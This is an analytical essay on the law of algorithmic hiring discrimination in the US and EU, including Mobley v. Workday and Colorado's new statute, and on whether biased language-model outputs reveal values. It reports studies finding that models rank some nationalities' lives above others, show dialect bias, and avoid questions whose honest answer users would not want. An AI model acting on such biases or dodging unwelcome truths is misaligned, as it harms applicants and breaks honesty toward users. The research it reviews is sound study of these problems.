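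Jordan Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that a Connecticut law that took effect on 1 October 2026 makes explicit that using an automated system is no defence to a discrimination claim. Colorado's new statute has a similar rule.

### Intent and effect in US and EU law

US employment law recognises two main kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait, and a claimant normally has to prove a discriminatory motive. A claim of disparate impact, which concerns the effects of a neutral-looking practice, requires no proof of motive.

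The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power had openly kept Black workers at a North Carolina power plant in the worst-paid department. When the Civil Rights Act made that illegal, the company began requiring a high-school diploma or passing scores on two general tests for the better jobs. In North Carolina, 34% of white men had finished high school but only 12% of Black men had. The lower courts found no intention to discriminate. The Supreme Court ruled against the company anyway, because it hadn't shown that the requirements were related to ability to do the work.

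Congress wrote the rule into the statute in 1991. A claimant must first identify a practice that causes a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that would have caused less disparity.

EU law makes a similar, but not identical, distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, direct discrimination is treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. It requires no hostile motive, and employers can justify it only in very narrow circumstances. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts people of some racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an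 appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

In Bulgaria, the electricity company CHEZ put its meters about 1.7 metres from the ground in most places, but six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district, where residents couldn't read them. It said it was preventing tampering. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons related to the residents' ethnic origin, for instance by assuming that Roma tamper with meters. Otherwise it would be indirect discrimination unless the company could justify it, and the court doubted that it could.

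The screener that favours recommendations is a fairly clear candidate for disparate impact in the United States and indirect discrimination in the EU. In both places, the dispute would be about whether recommendations help predict good work. The screener that responds to names is harder to classify. In the EU, a claimant could argue that it discriminates directly, because it treats equal applicants differently based on a sign of their origin. In the United States, the same claimant might be unable to prove that anybody had a racial motive, and would probably rely on disparate impact, as with the first screener. American law is thus closer to the volitional account when it requires proof of motive and to the structural account when it tests for disparate impact.

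But the law protects members of every race, so it doesn't fully fit a structural definition of racism. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that members of a majority group don't have to meet a higher standard of proof. A white applicant who lost an interview because of one of the preferences that Karvonen and Marks found could sue on the same terms as a Black applicant.

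### The law in December 2026

On 23 April 2025, President Trump directed federal agencies by executive order to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. That September, the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints that relied on disparate impact alone. In 2026, the Justice Department also issued an opinion against the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves, but fewer will be able to without the money and evidence a federal agency could have supplied.

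*Mobley v. Workday* is the most important of the private cases. According to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026), Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, claiming that its algorithm had discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate impact claims continue. She accepted that Workday might be liable as an agent of the employers who used its software, and warned that treating software decisions differently from human ones could gut discrimination law.

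In May 2025 Lin provisionally let people over 40 join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in June 2026 she refused to dismiss further claims. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* adds that she called it "odd" for Workday, a Californian company, to argue that California's civil rights laws didn't apply. By September, Black applicants were asking to sue as a class (BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026).

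Workday opposed this on 10 November 2026 and asked Lin to break up the age group too. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday argues that the proposed classes would include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers over six years, and that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of the 15,000. Workday also says that applicants report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This argument is weak, since most applications anywhere end in rejection or silence, and only a comparison of rates could show whether the features made a difference. The argument about who was scored is stronger, because nobody can repair an injury without knowing who suffered it. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

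Colorado has gone furthest in dividing responsibility between developer and employer. Its first AI law, from 2024, would have required both to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, but it never came into force. xAI challenged it in court in April 2026, and on 14 May the governor signed a narrower replacement. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's challenge delays it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan still treated that date as the deadline in *A view from DC* (20 November 2026).

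Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires developers of covered tools to tell employers about intended uses, known limitations and the kinds of data used in training. Employers must tell applicants that they use such a tool, explain within 30 days what part it played in a rejection, and offer a human review where commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have authority to overturn the decision and may not simply default to the tool's output.

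When an applicant proves discrimination under existing state law, the statute requires courts to divide fault between the developer and the employer according to how much each contributed. If a court awarded $100,000 and put 40% of the fault on the developer, the developer would owe $40,000 and the employer $60,000. The statute also voids contracts in which one of them promises to cover the other's liability for the other's own discrimination. Without that rule, a large developer could make its small customers agree to pay all the damages.

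The developer bears no share of the responsibility under these provisions if the employer used the tool in a way the developer neither intended nor marketed. The law's definition also excludes general chatbots if their developers don't market them for such decisions and their terms of use forbid that use. An employer who pastes résumés into an ordinary chatbot may therefore be solely responsible for the results, which is a good reason not to do it. But if a developer knows that its customers widely ignore the ban, its moral excuse is weaker than its legal one.

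How strictly Colorado will enforce the new duties is uncertain. The attorney general, who alone can enforce the duties to inform applicants and review decisions, has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, complains that this promise isn't binding and leaves businesses uncertain (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day, but as Zweifel-Keegan explains, they cover only tools that substantially replace human judgement. A firm can avoid them if someone who understands the output reviews it and has real power to change the decision. Colorado's law also covers tools that only assist human judgement, if their output affects the decision.

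The EU's AI Act classes hiring software as high-risk. It will require developers to manage risks and check their training data for bias, and employers to assign competent people to oversee the software. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Jordan Mills, 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 without changing their main content. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendment only delayed these demands.

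Until then, rejected applicants in the EU can still sue under the older discrimination law, but they may struggle to find out what happened. Galina Meister, a Russian-born software developer, applied twice for the same kind of job at a German firm and never got an interview. In 2012 the Court of Justice held that she had no right to know whom the firm had hired, although a court could count the firm's refusal to tell her as part of the evidence. An applicant rejected by a screener is in a similar position, and usually won't have the name of a person to ask.

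## Whether biased outputs show that a model holds values

Some companies publish documents describing the values they want their language models to have, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. If honest and considerate outputs show that a model has good values, biased outputs may show that it has bad ones.

### What valuing requires

Valuing something takes more than preferring it. A passenger may prefer window seats but not mind when only an aisle seat is free. According to Kubala's *Valuing and Believing Valuable* (2017), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler sets four conditions for valuing something. Someone who values opera believes that it is worthwhile, tends to have feelings about it, experiences those feelings as appropriate, and treats facts about opera as reasons when deciding what to do. Svavarsdóttir (2020) describes valuing as an attitude that gives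 people tendencies to feel, act and deliberate in certain ways that are stable across time and circumstances.

Kubala thinks the first condition is unnecessary. In Kubala's example, Rafael considers professional sport a waste of time. While living in Munich during the 2008 European football championship, he starts watching matches, learns about the players, and feels frustrated when Spain scores against Germany in the final. He isn't ashamed of any of this, but if asked, he still says football isn't worthwhile. Kubala argues that Rafael values football anyway. If so, a language model could value some people's lives less than others' even if it denied doing so.

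A person can also want something without valuing it much. In Zhang's *Does valuing ice cream sandwiches make one a true gourmand and connoisseur*, Peter comes to the shop every Sunday because he thinks ice cream sandwiches are good. Peta also thinks they are good, but she eats one only to win a bet. She would hardly ever buy one otherwise, so her choice is weak evidence of what matters to her. When a model picks one of two options because a prompt demands an answer, its choice may also be weak evidence of what it values.

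Biases and rules differ from values. A teacher who calls on boys more often without noticing is biased, but may not care more about what boys have to say. A shop assistant who refuses to sell beer to a sixteen-year-old may be following a rule he thinks is silly. A colleague who cares about children's health would also refuse, but would move a bottle left within a toddler's reach even though no rule requires it.

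These differences suggest four tests for a language model:

- **Stability:** does it make the same choice when someone rewords the question without changing its meaning?
- **Generality:** does the same priority appear in different kinds of task?
- **Consistent trade-offs:** do its choices fit together, so that improving an option never makes the model less likely to pick it?
- **Agreement:** does what it does match what it says?

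None of these tests can detect feelings. A model that passed them all might still value nothing in Scheffler's sense, but it would have the part of valuing that guides choices.

### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, claim that language models have value systems. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to say which they would prefer by answering "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options, and used the answers to estimate a utility for each outcome, a number for how strongly the model favours it. They allowed each utility to vary around an average μ with variance σ², so that the probability of choosing x over y is

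P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ turns the result into a probability, which is 50% when the averages are equal and about 84% when the fraction is 1. If these numbers also predict choices that the researchers left out of the calculation, the model's answers have a common order. These predictions improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model chooses x over y and y over z, but z over x.

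The researchers then calculated how many lives from one country a model would trade for lives from another. For each country, they fitted the utility curve U(N) = a ln(N) + b, where N is the number of lives. Suppose that a is 1 for both Americans and Japanese people, while b is 0 for Americans and 2.3 for Japanese people. One Japanese life then has a utility of 2.3, and so do ten American lives, since ln(10) is about 2.3. GPT-4o's answers implied roughly this ratio. They also ranked Chinese lives above American ones, and Pakistani lives above Chinese ones.

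Mazeika and colleagues suspect that these priorities come largely from training text, but argue that utilities have much more structure than simple biases. The utilities also generalized to some extent to open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

This is good evidence that the answers aren't random, but weaker evidence that the model values some lives more than others. The model has to choose which of two "observations about the state of the world" it would prefer, and the prompt doesn't imply that choosing one group leaves the other to die. A person could be gladder to hear of lives saved in a poor country, where rescue is less likely, without thinking that those lives are worth more. This might explain why Pakistan ranks above the United States, but not why Japan does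 too.

### When the wording changes the answer

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives from the same 11 countries on two rating scales. A four-point scale forced it to favour one side, and its answers produced a ranking of countries, as in the original study. A five-point scale added a middle option, "no preference", which GPT-4o chose for every pair. Khan and colleagues conclude that a model's apparent preferences largely result from how researchers ask for them.

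Their result shows that a forced choice may turn indifference into a ranking, because a model can break ties the same way every time without valuing one option more. But a habit of breaking ties can't explain an exchange rate of ten to one. If GPT-4o counted all lives equally, it should choose two American lives over one Japanese life, however it breaks ties. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so their experiment doesn't explain the size of the original ratio. The model may also have been trained to answer "no preference" on sensitive subjects, much as older models produced praise whenever a prompt mentioned African Americans. The experiment therefore undermines the claim that GPT-4o has a settled ranking of nationalities, but doesn't show that it treats them equally when it has to choose, as a résumé screener usually does.

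Small differences in format can change a model's answers even when the options stay the same. Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, and either reversed the order of the answers or asked for a number instead of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' answers often moved by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), 82 models answered a voting problem in two logically equivalent versions. They chose a particular option 4.3% of the time in one version and 68.8% of the time in the other. Wording influences people too, so holding a value can't require perfectly consistent answers, but a priority that nearly disappears when someone rephrases the question is probably not a value.

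*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that when models chose between investments, the order of their preferences was relatively stable but the strength was not. If the same is true of choices about lives, the order in which a model ranks countries is more reliable than the figure of ten American lives.

### Whether the trade-offs fit together

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) argues that researchers should check whether a model's moral choices have any consistent order before asking whether they match human judgements. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested for a demanding kind of order. They took outcomes from Mazeika's list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. One series might run from a village clinic that opens one morning a week to one that never closes. They compared every version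 with 30 fixed alternatives, such as a new national park. If a model picks the clinic over the park when the clinic opens four days a week, it should still pick the clinic when it opens five.

Across 16 model versions, the choices followed this rule throughout a series only 59.5% of the time on average, and the highest rate was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on. When the models compared two versions of an option directly, they picked the more attractive one 97.3% of the time, but they often failed to apply that judgement when something else was at stake.

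The rule is strict, because one small dip in seven steps counts as a failure, and Ajayi and colleagues didn't test how well people would do. The choices did mostly move in the right direction, but results differed greatly by subject. Models with reasoning on kept the full order in 89% of comparisons about lives and species, but only 43% about religion and 39% about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training text. A model may therefore have something like a value on one subject and only inconsistent reactions on another.

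Larger models were not reliably more consistent, contrary to what Mazeika and colleagues found. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4, both with and without reasoning. Reasoning made more difference than size, raising the full model's score from 41.3% to 58.6%.

### From choices to conduct

If a model cares which people survive, that preference should sometimes influence its work. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first repeated Mazeika's method and correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Then they had the models write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations for an imaginary competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low, such as saving the lives of people from a particular country.

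Judges who couldn't see the promised outcome preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Telling the models that the competition was important and that they had to do well clearly improved their work, which judges preferred 76.8% of the time. Promising to fund something harmful lowered the quality, and judges preferred that work to work done without a promise only 40.5% of the time.

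The first result doesn't prove that the models are indifferent, because a conscientious translator would do equally good work whichever country's people it helped, and even the low-ranked outcome saved lives in most of the comparisons. But the results for harmful causes show that consequences can affect these models' writing, which makes the lack of any effect from the country rankings stronger evidence of indifference.

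Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they had chosen. They define a preference as a disposition to choose, which leaves open whether models feel anything. The models tended to avoid long, tedious jobs, such as sorting words alphabetically, and questions whose honest answer the user wouldn't want to hear. The latter effect is equivalent to choosing such a question over an otherwise similar one about one time in seven. More capable models had stronger preferences and were less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Because each choice affected what the model did next, these choices are better evidence of motivation than answering "A" or "B" to a question about imaginary lives. However, they concern kinds of work, and preferring to explain concepts rather than discuss property is very different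 from having a view about whose life matters.

Priorities can also appear in routine tasks that don't mention values. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025), people and models edited an email, signed with a quotation from the Quran, to make it more professional. People kept the quotation 46% of the time, Claude 3 kept it 27% of the time, Gemini 1.5 never kept it, and GPT-4o almost always did. Claude's behaviour changed sharply when the quotation came from another religion. A human editor who kept one religion's scripture and cut another's would be expected to justify the difference. But to call this a value, one would want to see the same priority in other tasks, such as planning a holiday calendar.

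How closely models' choices match their stated values depends heavily on how researchers ask. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked sixteen values, such as truthfulness and justice, with the values they favoured in 3,000 dilemmas. A score of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. One large Llama model scored about 0.2 when it had to choose every time, but about 0.7 when it could answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions, because that removed its weakest answers. When models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, many nearly always did, and the score often fell to zero or below.

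Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own ranking into its instructions before the dilemmas. This made many models' choices match their rankings less closely, and did so consistently with Claude models, whereas a reminder ought to help a person who values honesty. Sixteen ranked values may be too many to apply at once, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the stated ranking was already guiding the choices.

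### Questionnaires about racism and sexism

Psychologists often measure prejudice with questionnaires, and researchers have begun giving these to language models. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, checked whether the scores mean anything. They gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and moral outlook. One item in the racism test is the statement that Black people would be as well off as white people if they tried harder.

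Some results suggested that the tests worked fairly well. Most models answered reworded items about as consistently as 150 human participants did. Models with higher racism scores also tended to have higher sexism scores, with a correlation of 0.47, as theories of prejudice predict. But many answers changed when the researchers listed the options in reverse order. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer to only 28% of the items on the racism test.

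Jung and colleagues then compared the scores with behaviour. For racism, they asked each model to recommend neighbourhoods to people moving to large American cities, changing only whether the person was Black or white. They measured how far the model steered white users towards better-off areas. For sexism, they looked for stereotyped language in reference letters. On both subjects, models that scored as less prejudiced on the questionnaire tended to behave worse. Within model families, larger models tended to have lower racism scores but a larger racial gap in their housing advice.

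An employer who used such a questionnaire to choose between models could pick the more biased one. The study covered only one practical task for each test, so another task might give a different result. Its explanation is plausible, though. A blunt statement about Black people or women can trigger a model's trained caution, while a request for a reference letter does not. Good and bad answers to such a questionnaire are therefore equally weak evidence of a model's values.

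### The parity argument

People who are impressed by a model's kindness may still dismiss its biases as leftovers from the training data. The parity argument challenges that combination:

1. Someone believes that a model values honesty and consideration because its outputs follow an honest and considerate pattern.
2. The same model's outputs also follow a pattern that would express a bad value in a person, such as caring less about members of some racial group.
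3. The evidence for the bad value is as strong as the evidence for the good one, and there is no other relevant difference between them.
4. So this person should either accept that the model has the bad value or stop treating patterned outputs as enough to show the good one.

The argument doesn't show that models have values, because a sceptic can accept every step and still conclude that they have none, good or bad. Whether the argument is sound depends on the third premise, which may be true of one pair of patterns and false of another.

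Biased outputs don't seem to show that the models Zhou and Ackerman tested hold values. The models' rankings of nationalities predicted their further choices of the same kind, but made no detectable difference to their writing. Harmful causes did affect their writing. So one can consistently think that these models have some aversion to harm without thinking that they value one nationality more than another. Even that aversion may be closer to a rule than a value, because Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to reject.

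Dialect bias is a harder case for people who credit models with good values. Hofmann and colleagues found that bias against African American English affected the adjectives, jobs and verdicts that GPT-4 and older models chose, so it was fairly general. If that bias was only an association between words, the same may be true of those models' politeness. The evidence for good values is also not always strong. The models that Wang and colleagues tested avoided unwelcome truths when they could choose another question, which is not how we expect someone who values honesty to behave.

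One possible difference is endorsement, since a model will usually affirm racial equality and reject the suggestion that it looks down on anybody. Scheffler's conditions give this some weight, because people who value something don't regard their concern for it as a mistake. But Rafael shows that a person can value what he won't call worthwhile, and the questionnaire study shows that a model's statements may reveal little. A more informative test would be to show a model pairs of its own decisions about applicants who differ only in dialect. If it recognised the gap as a mistake and then stopped making it in quite different tasks, its commitment to equality would be influencing its behaviour. An apology without that change would be little evidence of such a commitment.

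### Values that developers intended

A developer can also point to a difference in intent, since it trained the good values on purpose. In the January 2026 version of its constitution, Anthropic hopes that Claude will hold its values as its own, and generally favours good judgement over strict rules. OpenAI's Model Spec mainly describes how its models should behave. Neither company set out to make a model that rates people lower for their dialect.

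What others intended for someone is a poor test of what that person values, however. Parents may raise a daughter to be generous and find that she has become a snob, but her snobbery is still her own. Wang and colleagues argue that what developers reward does not easily explain several of the preferences they found, such as the aversion to tedious work. So a model can acquire stable preferences that nobody intended.

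Deliberate training might even count against a value being the model's own. Zhang discusses the view that a value isn't authentically yours if you acquired it in a way that stopped you from evaluating it. On this view, if a hypnotist made you love opera and left you unable to question that love, it wouldn't be authentically yours. Whether training a model resembles hypnosis or an ordinary upbringing depends on whether the model can later examine what it has learned and reject some of it. The same test applies to prejudices absorbed from the internet and principles from a constitution, so it gives no reason to think the good values are more the model's own.

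Deliberate training can provide evidence of how a model will behave in new situations. A developer that rewarded honesty in thousands of varied situations has reason to expect honesty in new ones, but no such reason to expect an accidental bias to spread to them. But training on a written standard may also teach a model to describe itself in the standard's terms, regardless of how it behaves. In Mahajan and colleagues' study, models ranked sixteen values taken from Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, and the rankings matched the models' choices under some ways of asking but not others.

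Developers could therefore support their claims by looking for unwelcome values as carefully as for welcome ones. According to Wang and colleagues, the reports Anthropic published with Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos cover preferences between tasks on five dimensions: harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency. None of these dimensions covers how a model treats different groups of people. If a company uses "values" to mean only stable tendencies in what a model chooses, then a stable tendency to rate speakers of African American English lower is also a value. If the company means something more, such as caring about people and acting for their sake, it needs evidence that the model's good values meet that definition too.
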